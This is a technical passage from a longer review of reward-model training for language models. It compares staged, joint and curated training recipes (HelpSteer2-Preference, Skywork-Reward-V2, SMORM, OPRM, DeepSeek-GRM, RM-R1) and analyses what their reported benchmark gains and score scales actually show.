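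Label errors affect the scale too. Suppose that one response in each of many similar pairs is clearly better, but a fifth of the labels are reversed at random. If the network can't tell which labels are wrong, it fits the average of all the labels. With targets of 0.999 and 0.001, that average is 0.80 and the best-fitting score difference is 1.4. With the labels corrected, the difference is 6.9. A careful last stage can therefore increase score differences even where the noisy stage already had the order right. Systematic errors, such as a bias that a whole ensemble shares, can instead produce large differences in the wrong direction.

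Labels based on preference strength need more caution. An annotator who calls a response "much better" is describing the size of a difference, while a soft label is the proportion of people who would choose that response. If everyone notices a small improvement, the preference is weak but its probability is close to 1. Score differences learned from these labels are not measured log odds unless the developer checks the conversion from strength to probability against repeated votes.

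Soft labels also leave the zero point of the reward scale undefined, because the loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A tie, for example, means only that the two responses are equally good, and both may be poor.

Cohere used its reward models in three ways, which need different information from the scores. To build multilingual training data, it collected responses from several models and kept the one with the highest score, which requires only the order of the scores. Its reinforcement-learning loss compares pairs of responses to the same prompt, so a constant added to both scores cancels, but the scale of the differences matters. It also selected code examples that its reward models rated highly. If that selection applied one threshold to all prompts, it needed score levels that were comparable across prompts, and nothing in the description of the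 reward model's training would make them so.

### Memorisation and the number of epochs

The evidence on training for more than one epoch is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting with several epochs, with a clearly worse validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model that performed better after a single epoch than after longer training. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), however, reports that evaluation accuracy did not fall significantly even after five epochs.

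Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Under plain labels, each further pass tends to widen the score differences on the training pairs, because the loss has no finite optimum. The resulting overconfidence can raise the validation loss even if accuracy does not fall, so extra epochs may distort the size of the score differences before they worsen the ranking. Soft labels limit the widening, though a network can still memorise each pair's target. Cohere does not say whether the collapse it saw was in loss or in accuracy.

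*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), reports the most systematic test. It introduces a harder successor to RewardBench in which most items require the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. They trained reward models from the language models Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). The Tulu preference data contain about 270,000 pairs and the Skywork data about 80,000. The table gives average scores on the new benchmark.

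| Starting model | Training pairs | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tulu | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch raised the average in four of the five settings, and a third never improved on the second. Some of the gains are small, and the 0.3-point gain for Qwen could easily be chance, since two models with the same listed settings elsewhere in the paper score 60.0 and 59.1. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points are harder to attribute to chance, and eight of the 18 best models listed in the paper were trained for two epochs. Malik and colleagues also found that extra epochs did not inherently harm the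 reward models' later use.

Accuracy fell with every pass only at the highest learning rate, and the learning rate in Cohere's first stage peaked at twice that value. So the collapse may be due as much to the high rate as to the repetition, though the comparison is loose because the batch sizes, data and models differ. A low rate doesn't guarantee that repetition is safe either, since the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* did best with one epoch at $2\times10^{-6}$. That model is about nine times the size of those in the table, and larger networks may memorise more easily. The evidence doesn't support a universal limit of one epoch, so a developer with few careful labels should at least try a second pass over them at a low rate.

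### Cleaning the labels before training

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a "two-stage" method in which both stages select and relabel data. They collected 40 million public preference pairs, kept 26 million, and trained their main reward models on all 26 million with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate final stage on the most carefully checked labels.

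Their first curation stage ran for eight rounds. In each round they trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on pairs that people had checked. For each checked pair, they then retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved up to eight if the reward model had the order wrong, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, if it was right with predicted probability $p$. Strong language models labelled the new pairs after reading similar human-checked examples.

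This retrieval rule depends on the size of the score differences as well as the order. A correct prediction with $p=0.6$ leads to four new pairs, and one with $p=0.9$ leads to one. Doubling all the score differences would raise 0.6 to 0.69 and reduce the four pairs to three, although the model would still order every pair the same way.

The second curation stage needed no further human labels. Liu and colleagues trained a separate "gold" reward model only on the human-checked pairs. One of their filters kept a pair only if its label matched the gold model's preference and that of either language-model judges or the best first-stage reward model. The team also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models together kept and 92% of those they reversed.

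To see what the curation added, Liu and colleagues compared average benchmark scores during the first stage, using an early version of the data with 16 million pairs.

| Training data | Initial data | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
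| Filtering by models without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with reversed labels | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

Filtering leaves fewer pairs, so quantity cannot explain the second row's advantage over the first. A model given another 12 million unfiltered pairs in the second stage did not beat the one trained on the initial data. When the added pairs were curated, scores kept rising as their number grew, with the largest gains in the second stage. The returns diminished quickly, however. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

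The benefit of having people check the labels depended on how they did it. In one test the starting model averaged 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. Adding notes on the task and on what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, which included search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2. The careful data that should come last therefore needs a stricter definition than "human-labelled".

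These results seem to conflict with those of WorldPM, which improved on many tests as its unfiltered forum votes grew to 15 million pairs. The sources of the data may explain the difference. More than 99% of the pairs that Liu and colleagues collected contain prompts or responses written by language models, and language models also supplied many of the labels in such public datasets. Individual mistakes can cancel out across the many people who vote on forums, but a few language models may share the same mistakes, which more labels would only repeat.

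The reversed labels also warrant some caution because Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously check this part of the data, and some of the original labels may record real minority preferences. Better benchmark scores don't prove that the original labels were wrong, since reversing a minority preference also brings the training data closer to a benchmark that reflects the majority.

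The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 96.4% on RewardBench and 86.4% on RMB, well above the scores Cohere reported. The data and starting models differ too much for this to be evidence against staged training, but it shows that a strong reward model can be trained without a final stage of careful labels if the developer cleans the data first. The two approaches can also be combined. Cohere's first stage already contained relabelled pairs, and Liu and colleagues could have finished with a short run on their human-checked pairs. Neither team compared staged and mixed training on the same cleaned data.

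### Ordering pairs by difficulty

Three papers from 2026 order preference pairs by difficulty instead of reliability. They follow curriculum learning, the idea that a network learns better if it sees easy examples before hard ones. All three train a language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, so they are only indirect evidence about how to train reward models.

Papers measure the difficulty of a preference pair in different ways. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) uses the gap between the two responses' ratings, which needs no extra computation if the dataset already contains ratings. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which studies replies to online reviews, sorts pairs from the largest contrast between responses to the smallest. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures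 how well the model, before safety training, distinguishes the safe response from the unsafe one, then sorts the whole dataset with the largest margin first.

A developer could sort pairs for a reward model in the same way, using the score differences from an earlier version of the model. Any constant that is added to every score for a prompt cancels in the difference, so pairs from different prompts can go in one list.

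Hard pairs often have unreliable labels, because when two responses are nearly equal in quality, annotators are more likely to disagree and a single label is more likely to be wrong. An easy-to-hard order therefore tends to put the least reliable labels last, the reverse of Cohere's order. Training from easy to hard may also change the scale of the scores. With accurate soft labels, close pairs have targets near 0.5 and pull score differences towards zero, while gold-standard pairs with a target of 0.999 pull them towards 6.9. A developer can use an easy-to-hard order and still finish with reliable labels only by paying for careful labels on the hard pairs, which take the most work to label.

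## Ratings first, comparisons second

Stages can also differ in the kind of label they use. A developer can train a reward model first on ratings of single responses, with the regression loss, and then on comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry loss. Ratings can set the zero point of the scores, but the second stage may shift it while improving the ranking of responses, because comparisons do not constrain the zero point.

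Testing this order requires both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. No public dataset had both until *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released a matched set. The team, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, built on the company's earlier dataset HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each.

### Two judgements of the same pair

Annotators first rated each of two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For helpfulness, 4 meant perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. They then compared the two responses on a form with seven options. Six were for marking one response or the other as slightly better, better or much better. The seventh was for pairs in which neither response was valid, and the team discarded those labels. The team left out a tie option because it wanted annotators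 to look closely for small differences.

The instructions define each strength by how the responses differ. "Slightly better" is for responses that are equally correct and follow the prompt equally well, but differ a little in clarity or formatting. "Much better" is for cases such as one correct answer and one wrong one.

Three to five people judged most pairs. For each pair, the team averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result to a whole number between −3 and 3. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest judgements differed by more than two points, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Much of that rise comes from the procedure itself, since keeping only the three most similar judgements removes disagreement.

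Ratings and comparisons contain mostly the same information. Preference strength has a 0.90 correlation with the difference in helpfulness ratings, though annotators gave both judgements in one sitting, which may have made them more consistent. But among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a consistent preference for one response. If two responses are both rated 3, the regression loss pushes their scores together, while training on a comparison can still push them apart. Only the ratings show whether both responses are excellent or both are poor.

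An experiment without a reward model suggests that the extra detail is useful. Wang and colleagues trained a language model directly on pairs, using Rafailov and colleagues' method. The model scored 52.8% on Arena Hard and 40.4% on AlpacaEval when trained on the new comparisons, compared with 47.7% and 32.6% when trained on pairs the team derived from the helpfulness ratings.

### Using the strength of a preference

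The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores the strength of a preference. Write $d$ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Wang and colleagues compared two losses that use $m$:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(d-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(d).$$

The margin loss comes from Meta's Llama 2 work, and the scaled loss is the team's own. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the network a "much better" pair three times. The table gives the losses for such a pair.

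| Score difference $d$ | Ordinary loss | Margin loss, $m=3$ | Scaled loss, $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is still large when the model orders a pair correctly but the gap between its scores is below 3. The scaled loss is small in that case and is large mainly for serious mistakes. The team suspects that the margin loss can move a model away from predictions that were already correct. They also expect label errors to affect the scaled loss less, because annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, which get the lowest weight.

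Score differences also mean different things under the two losses. If a fifth of the labels on similar "much better" pairs are reversed, the ordinary loss is lowest when the score difference equals the log odds, 1.4, as before. The scaled loss is lowest at the same difference, because the factor of 3 multiplies every term. The margin loss is lowest at 4.1, so its score differences are no longer log odds.

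The scaled loss preserves log odds only when conflicting labels have the same strength. If four annotators call response A slightly better and one calls B much better, the weights are 4 against 3, and the best score difference drops to $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29. A still scores higher than B, but the difference now depends on both how many people prefer a response and how strongly.

### The staged recipe

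Wang and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to predict helpfulness ratings, with two passes over HelpSteer2. They then trained the resulting model on the comparisons for one pass in batches of 128, which is only about 53 updates. They hoped that the first-stage regression model would be a better starting point than the plain language model, whose loss on comparisons is high at first.

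Training for more than one epoch on the comparisons drastically raised the validation loss and lowered accuracy on RewardBench. Malik and colleagues often saw a gain from a second epoch, but their models were about a tenth of the size and they used at least ten times as many pairs.

The table shows the RewardBench results. "Overall" is the plain average of the four main sections, without Prior Sets.

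| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
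| Helpfulness, then ordinary | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

A model trained only on ratings scores 93.0, and one trained only on comparisons does about as well, at 92.7, provided that its loss uses the strength of each preference. Training on ratings first and comparisons second raises the score to 93.7. However, adding a second stage does not always help. With the ordinary loss, it lowered the regression model's score from 93.0 to 92.7, and with the margin loss it made no difference.

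### Does the order matter?

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary information in the two kinds of label. The gain is small. Compared with regression alone, the staged model gets seven more items right out of 456 in Chat Hard, three more out of 358 in Chat and two fewer out of 740 in Safety, and it scores 0.9 points higher in Reasoning. With 2,985 items split into sections of such unequal size, an overall score near 94 has a standard error of about half a point. Comparing the two models on the same items is more precise than this suggests, by an amount that depends on how many items they answer differently.

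The team's model selection also favours high scores. They tried three learning rates for each kind of training, scored up to four checkpoints per model on RewardBench and reported the best result. This applies to every row of the table, but the staged model presumably benefited twice, because it starts from a regression model chosen the same way.

Several variations on the staged recipe help to show where the gain comes from.

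| Change to the staged recipe | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7 |
| Second stage on pairs derived from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Comparisons first, ratings second | 92.2 |
| Pairs with widely spread judgements kept in | 92.7 |
| The same, and all judgements averaged, not just the closest three | 92.3 |
| Prompts that resemble RewardBench prompts removed | 93.3 |

In the second row, the second stage used pairs derived from the ratings, which changed the loss but added no new judgements. The model scored 92.9, no better than with regression alone, so the gain appears to come from the new labels. The data-cleaning rows support this, since careless processing of the same comparisons lowered the score by more than the second stage had raised it.

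The reversed order did worse, but this may have little to do with what the model learns from each kind of label. After training on comparisons, the scores spanned tens of points, and the regression stage then had to pull them towards targets between 0 and 4. The team thinks the very large initial losses may have done more harm than starting with a fresh output layer would have. Rescaling the scores before the second stage, or replacing the output layer, would have tested the order more fairly.

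The last row makes the whole comparison harder to trust. After submitting the paper, the team learned that 42 of their prompts shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt, often because both used a common template. Removing these prompts, 0.4% of the total, lowered the score by 0.4 points. The team calls the effect minimal, but it is more than half of the gain from staging. Either the overlap raised the score, or small changes in the data move it by that much anyway.

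These results leave open whether a mixed run, with both losses applied throughout, would have done as well.

### Extrapolating the weights

The last 0.4 points came without any further training. Wang and colleagues used ExPO, a method that takes the change in the weights between two models and extends it. They don't print a formula, but their factors, all somewhat above 1, fit

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{reg}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{staged}}-\theta_{\text{reg}}),$$

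where $\theta_{\text{reg}}$ are the weights after regression and $\theta_{\text{staged}}$ those after the second stage. With $\alpha=1$ this is the staged model. With the chosen value of 1.52, every weight moves about half as far again in the direction that the comparisons had pushed it. The idea is that a short, cautious stage may stop before it has gone far enough.

Extrapolation also changes the size of score differences. If scores change roughly in proportion to the weights, a pair of responses whose score difference grew from 0.1 to 2.1 in the second stage ends up with a difference of about 3.1. This raises the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response from 89% to 96% without any new labels.

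The team searched for the factor in two rounds. They first tried the ten values from 1.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, and 1.6 was best. They then tried the 19 values from 1.51 to 1.69 in steps of 0.01. They don't say which data they used to compare these models, but it was probably RewardBench, which they also used to choose checkpoints and to set the weights of the five attributes in the first row of the results. If so, they chose the factor on the same benchmark they report, and 94.1 is the best of 28 scores.

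The scores in the search also seem noisy. A factor of 1.5 scored lower than 1.6 in the first round, but 1.52 scored higher than 1.6 in the second. A smooth curve with a single peak would not normally produce this pattern, so the score probably jumps up and down between neighbouring factors. A developer who wants to use extrapolation should choose the factor on separate data and expect a gain smaller than 0.4 points.

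### Training on both at once

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* tests a mixed run, though with other models and data. Its method, SMORM, attaches two output layers to one network. One gives a single score and is trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other gives one score per attribute and is trained on ratings with the regression loss. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of label shape the shared network throughout. The comparisons and ratings can cover different responses.

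The table shows the average RewardBench score for each output layer when trained alone and when trained jointly. The runs with 40,000 comparisons used the ratings in HelpSteer2, and those with 400,000 used the GPT-written ratings in UltraFeedback.

| Starting model | Comparisons | Comparison layer, alone | Comparison layer, joint | Rating layer, alone | Rating layer, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
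| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training improved both layers in every setting, by far more than the 0.7 points that NVIDIA gained from staging, but these models started from much lower scores and had more room to improve. Joint training also has a smaller lead over GRM, a stronger baseline that adds a text-generation loss to the comparison loss. With Mistral, GRM's best versions scored 76.4 and 79.5, only 1.4 and 0.3 points below the jointly trained comparison layer.

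In one experiment, the researchers turned the existing ratings into pairs, so both layers of a 3-billion-parameter model were trained on effectively the same information. The rating layer's average rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. At NVIDIA, pairs derived from ratings had not helped. The results may differ because the rating layer here started out scoring about as well as guessing, which gives 50. A second loss on the same labels may help a network that has barely learned the task but not one that already gets 93% right.

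The shared network seems to matter more than having two scores. In another experiment, the researchers trained a comparison model and a rating model separately and combined their outputs. When this combination was used to choose the best of up to 405 responses, it did worse than the comparison model alone because the rating model was weak. The jointly trained comparison layer did better than both, even though the rating layer wasn't used to choose the response. The researchers evaluated these choices with a larger reward model, not with human raters.

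The paper also claims that, under its assumptions, a response with a comparison score of at least $\tau$ has an average attribute score of at least $c\tau-\varepsilon$, where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. If $\varepsilon$ were small, a threshold on the comparison score would guarantee a minimum rating. In the proof, however, $\varepsilon$ becomes very large if some feature in the shared representation hardly differs between the two responses in a pair. Features that describe the prompt are of this kind, and they also allow the score level to drift from one prompt to the next. The theorem therefore does little to justify a threshold when score levels drift between prompts.

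The main experiments compare joint training with training on one loss at a time and include no staged run, while NVIDIA tested staging without joint training. Together, the two papers show that ratings and comparisons can complement each other, but they don't establish which order is best.

### Learning only how to weigh the ratings

ArmoRM also trains on ratings first and comparisons second, but its second stage can change much less. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the first stage trains a model to predict ratings on several attributes. The second uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train only a gating layer, a small network that sets how much each attribute counts in the final score. The loss includes a scaling variable, which can convert differences in rating points into log odds without changing the ratings' scale.

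Comparisons therefore cannot alter the attribute scores. If the gating layer's weights are positive and sum to one, the final score also stays within the range of the ratings, unlike that of NVIDIA's staged model.

Scores can stay in range and still follow different standards for different prompts. Suppose a response is rated 2 for correctness and 4 for coherence. If the gating layer gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and coherence 0.2, the response scores 2.4. If the weights are reversed for another prompt, an equally correct and coherent response scores 3.6. A threshold of 3 would reject the first response and accept the second. This may be right if correctness matters less for the second prompt, but comparisons within a prompt can't confirm it. In HelpSteer2 the average coherence rating is 3.64 out of 4, so moving weight to coherence would usually raise scores even if the responses stayed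 the same.

ArmoRM used 585,400 rated examples in the first stage and about a million examples in the second. It averages 90.4 on the four main sections of RewardBench. An 8-billion-parameter SMORM model with its own gating layer matched this score with only 20,000 rated responses and 80,000 comparisons, although it started from a newer language model.

### What happens to the meaning of a rating

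After the first stage of NVIDIA's recipe, a developer can interpret a score without comparing it to others. Scores typically lie between 0 and 4, and a 3 stands for a mostly helpful response. But the regression loss trains the network to predict the average rating, so a score of 3 can mean either that raters would agree on 3 or that half would give 2 and half would give 4.

After the second stage and the extrapolation, the scores for RewardBench responses ran from −33.50 to 2.654. Scores can fall like this because all responses share the same weights, so updates that separate the responses in one pair can shift the level of many others, and the data no longer contains ratings that would correct the shift. The loss itself doesn't favour lower scores, since it depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair. If scores move in proportion to the weights, about a third of the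 fall comes from the extrapolation.

Wang and colleagues conclude that comparison-trained models support only relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to a prompt. They recommend the regression model for selecting training data by an absolute threshold. They note that a RewardBench response with a score of −15 is equally likely to be chosen or rejected, so the score alone doesn't show whether the response is good.

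The recommendation is sound, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because "chosen" and "rejected" are relative labels. In Chat Hard the rejected response may be quite good, and elsewhere the chosen one may be mediocre. Even a perfectly calibrated rating would have some value at which chosen and rejected responses are equally common. A more direct test would compare the final scores with helpfulness ratings across prompts, for example on held-out HelpSteer2 responses. If the two still rose together, a simple conversion might recover most of the lost meaning, but no single conversion would do so if the relationship varied from prompt to prompt.

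The loss of level did no visible harm in reinforcement learning. The team used the final reward model with REINFORCE, which sampled four responses to each prompt and subtracted from each score the average of the other three. This subtraction cancels any constant shared by a prompt's scores. The policy's score on Arena Hard rose from 55.7% to 85.0%. With PPO, which uses a second network to predict how high the scores for a prompt will be, the policy reached only 58.6%. The team attributes this to errors in those predictions. Scores whose level varies by 36 points may be harder to predict, though the team did not test this.

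They also ran PPO with an older regression reward model, and the policy scored 49.3%, below its starting point. That comparison is weak evidence about the second stage, because the older model was built on a weaker language model and scored only 88.8 on RewardBench.

A developer who needs both uses can keep the regression model for thresholds and the staged model for reinforcement learning, but this means running two large networks. Joint training is an alternative that takes less compute, since the rating layer continues to learn from ratings while the comparison layer learns from pairs. However, accuracy on pairs doesn't show whether the jointly trained model's ratings stay accurate.

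### Scores as a distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to give one score both properties. Its model, OPRM, is a language model that reads a prompt and a response. Its probabilities for the numerals 1 to 9 as the next token give a distribution over ratings, so it needs no new output layer. The final score is the average of this distribution. For instance, if the model puts 0.5 on 7 and 0.5 on 8, the score is 7.5.

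Training uses comparisons. If $p_c(s)$ and $p_r(s)$ are the probabilities of rating $s$ for the chosen and the rejected response, the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen one is

$$P=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_c(s)\sum_{s'<s}p_r(s'),$$

which is the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. The loss is $-\log P$. On the same 32-billion-parameter language model, it gave results 1.1 to 2.1 points better than the Bradley-Terry loss.

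Even on a bounded scale, the comparisons leave open both the level of the scores and the size of the gap between them. $P=1$ whether the model is certain that the chosen and rejected responses deserve 9 and 8, 2 and 1, or 9 and 1. Yet the model gave scores above 5 to most of 100 responses that experts had picked as good, and below 5 to most of 100 that they had picked as bad. That ability must come largely from something other than the comparisons, probably from the rating criteria in the model's instructions and what the language model already associates with the numerals.

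To anchor the scale, the researchers added labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses, corresponding to ratings of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3. In a first version, the loss counted only probability inside the right ranges, so it did not favour a 9 over a 7 for a good response. The final version, region flooding tuning, widens the set of rating combinations that count, so that the loss again favours higher ratings for chosen responses and lower ones for rejected responses. Examples with and without quality labels can go into the same run, so the method does not need a separate stage.

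With these labels, the 32-billion-parameter model's scores for most of the experts' good responses moved into the range from 7 to 9, and its scores for most of the bad ones moved into the range from 1 to 3. Its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 10.6% to 5.2% on RewardBench. The accuracies reported beside these errors don't match the paper's main results, so those accuracies may measure how well the model assigns the three quality levels rather than how well it compares pairs. The experts had also picked clear cases, whereas a threshold would mostly be applied to responses near the boundary.

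Anchoring lowered ranking accuracy on RewardBench at all four model sizes, from 91.3% to 88.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers attribute this drop to the quality labels, most of which came from an AI system with light manual correction. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark with verifiable answers, anchoring raised accuracy at all four sizes, from 66.1% to 67.3% for the same model.

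With careful human labels for 31,000 role-playing examples, the anchored model did better than the plain one on every measure. The test had 500 prompts with five to ten responses each. After training on the role-playing examples and an equal amount of general data without quality labels, the anchored model's highest-scoring response was at least "normal" for 59.3% of prompts, compared with 54.3% for a Bradley-Terry model and 31.3% for a random choice. The anchored model still gave its top score to a bad response for about two prompts in five.

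## Staged training of reward models that write out their reasoning

Like OPRM, a generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer, but it writes out a judgement, from which a program extracts a number or a choice. The text can include intermediate steps, such as working through a mathematics problem before marking two answers to it, and people can read it. Some generative reward models give each response a number, while others pick the better of two responses and so can't rate a single one.

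### Why the training has two stages

Preference pairs come with labels but no written judgements for a reward model to imitate, so developers usually begin by having a language model write some. They keep the judgements whose verdicts agree with the labels and train the reward model to reproduce them. This supervised stage is called distillation if a stronger model wrote the judgements. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model writes several judgements about each pair, a program checks each verdict against the label, and training makes the judgements with correct verdicts more probable.

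Supervised training teaches the format and some useful criteria, but its loss weights every word equally, as Huang, Tu and colleagues point out in *VA-Judger* (2026). A model can therefore closely imitate the style of a judgement and still get the verdict wrong.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for reinforcement learning. Suppose a shortcut, such as preferring the longer response, leads to the right verdict in 99% of the selected judgements but only 90% of ordinary pairs. Imitating the selected judgements penalises the shortcut in 1% of cases, while reinforcement learning on ordinary pairs penalises it in 10%. The argument assumes that selection removes mainly the cases where the shortcut fails. The advantage comes from the wider range of pairs, so supervised training would share it if someone could supply good judgements for the difficult pairs.

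### DeepSeek-GRM step by step

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built on the 27-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. Given a prompt and any number of responses, it writes principles, which are criteria specific to that prompt. It then writes a critique and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response.

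A preliminary test suggested that the principles matter. Without this training, Gemma 2 scored 59.1% on RewardBench's Chat Hard section with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that had led to correct scores. The researchers used the test labels to select GPT-4o's principles, so the last figure overstates what a model could achieve without those labels.

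For the supervised stage, a larger DeepSeek model wrote three judgements of each item in the preference data. The team rejected any judgement that didn't score the best response above all the others. If all three passed, the team dropped the item as too easy.

The model judged some items wrongly on every attempt, so the team also asked it for judgements with the best response named in the prompt, and again rejected the wrong ones. These hinted judgements sometimes went straight to the given answer without criticising the responses properly, especially on reasoning tasks. The team kept 186,000 judgements in total and mixed them with 1.07 million general instruction examples.

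DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning used 237,000 items, excluding those that a weaker model got right in all three attempts. The model writes four judgements of each item. A judgement gets a reward of 1 if it gives the best response the highest score, with no ties, and −1 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average of the four and makes the better judgements more probable. If all four rewards are the same, the comparison provides no signal, which is a good reason to leave out easy items.

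A penalty keeps the model close to its supervised version. Of the four penalty strengths tested, the strongest was the most stable. When the penalty was too weak, the model tended to collapse on some kinds of prompt. On 128 GPUs, the supervised stage took 19.2 hours and reinforcement learning took 15.6 hours.

The reward depends only on which response scores highest, so scores of 6 and 5 get the same reward as scores of 9 and 2. Like OPRM's comparisons, it doesn't fix the level of the scores or the size of the gap between them. Some training items contain a single response to a question with a checkable answer, and the target is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. These items train the model to judge one response by itself, but they don't establish what a 7 means on the ordinary scale.

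### RM-R1 and the effect of removing a stage

RM-R1 reads two responses and chooses one, ending its output with "A" or "B" instead of numbers. It first classifies the task. For a chat task, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria and compares the responses against it. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself before looking for errors.

Chen and colleagues distilled about 8,700 judgements from two commercial models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first versions, and about a quarter reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 then received each faulty judgement with the correct answer and wrote a new one. This resembles DeepSeek's hinted sampling, so it may produce the same shortcuts. Chen and colleagues then trained the reward model on 64,000 pairs using reinforcement learning with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

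Both teams tested the effect of leaving out each stage. The table gives RewardBench averages for DeepSeek-GRM and for the version of RM-R1 built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

| Training | DeepSeek-GRM | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| Supervised judgements only | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| Both | 86.0 | 91.4 |

Either stage alone provides more than half of the total gain, so the two partly substitute for each other. In RM-R1, distillation before reinforcement learning adds only 0.6 points, which is close to the benchmark's noise level. In Chen and colleagues' results, it raises the Chat score by 3.0 points and lowers the Reasoning score by 1.1, although they claim that it helps "across all axes". For DeepSeek-GRM, the supervised judgements add 2.0 points. They raise the average over four benchmarks by 1.2 points, from 68.7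 to 69.9.

Distillation may matter more for stability than for accuracy. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning from a cold start improved for most of the run and then collapsed, while the run that started from distilled judgements improved smoothly. The cold-start run also earned rewards for correct formatting, so distillation may not explain all of the difference.

Reinforcement learning adds 2.4 points to the distilled RM-R1 on RewardBench and 2.0 on an average of three benchmarks, from 79.2 to 81.2. It also brings in seven times as much data. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues trained the distilled model on the full data to give only the final choice, without reasoning. Its average fell to 77.8, so more labels alone were not enough to produce the gain. About three quarters of the gap between this model and RM-R1 comes from one benchmark, RMB,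 where this model scored 65.4 and RM-R1 scored 73.0.

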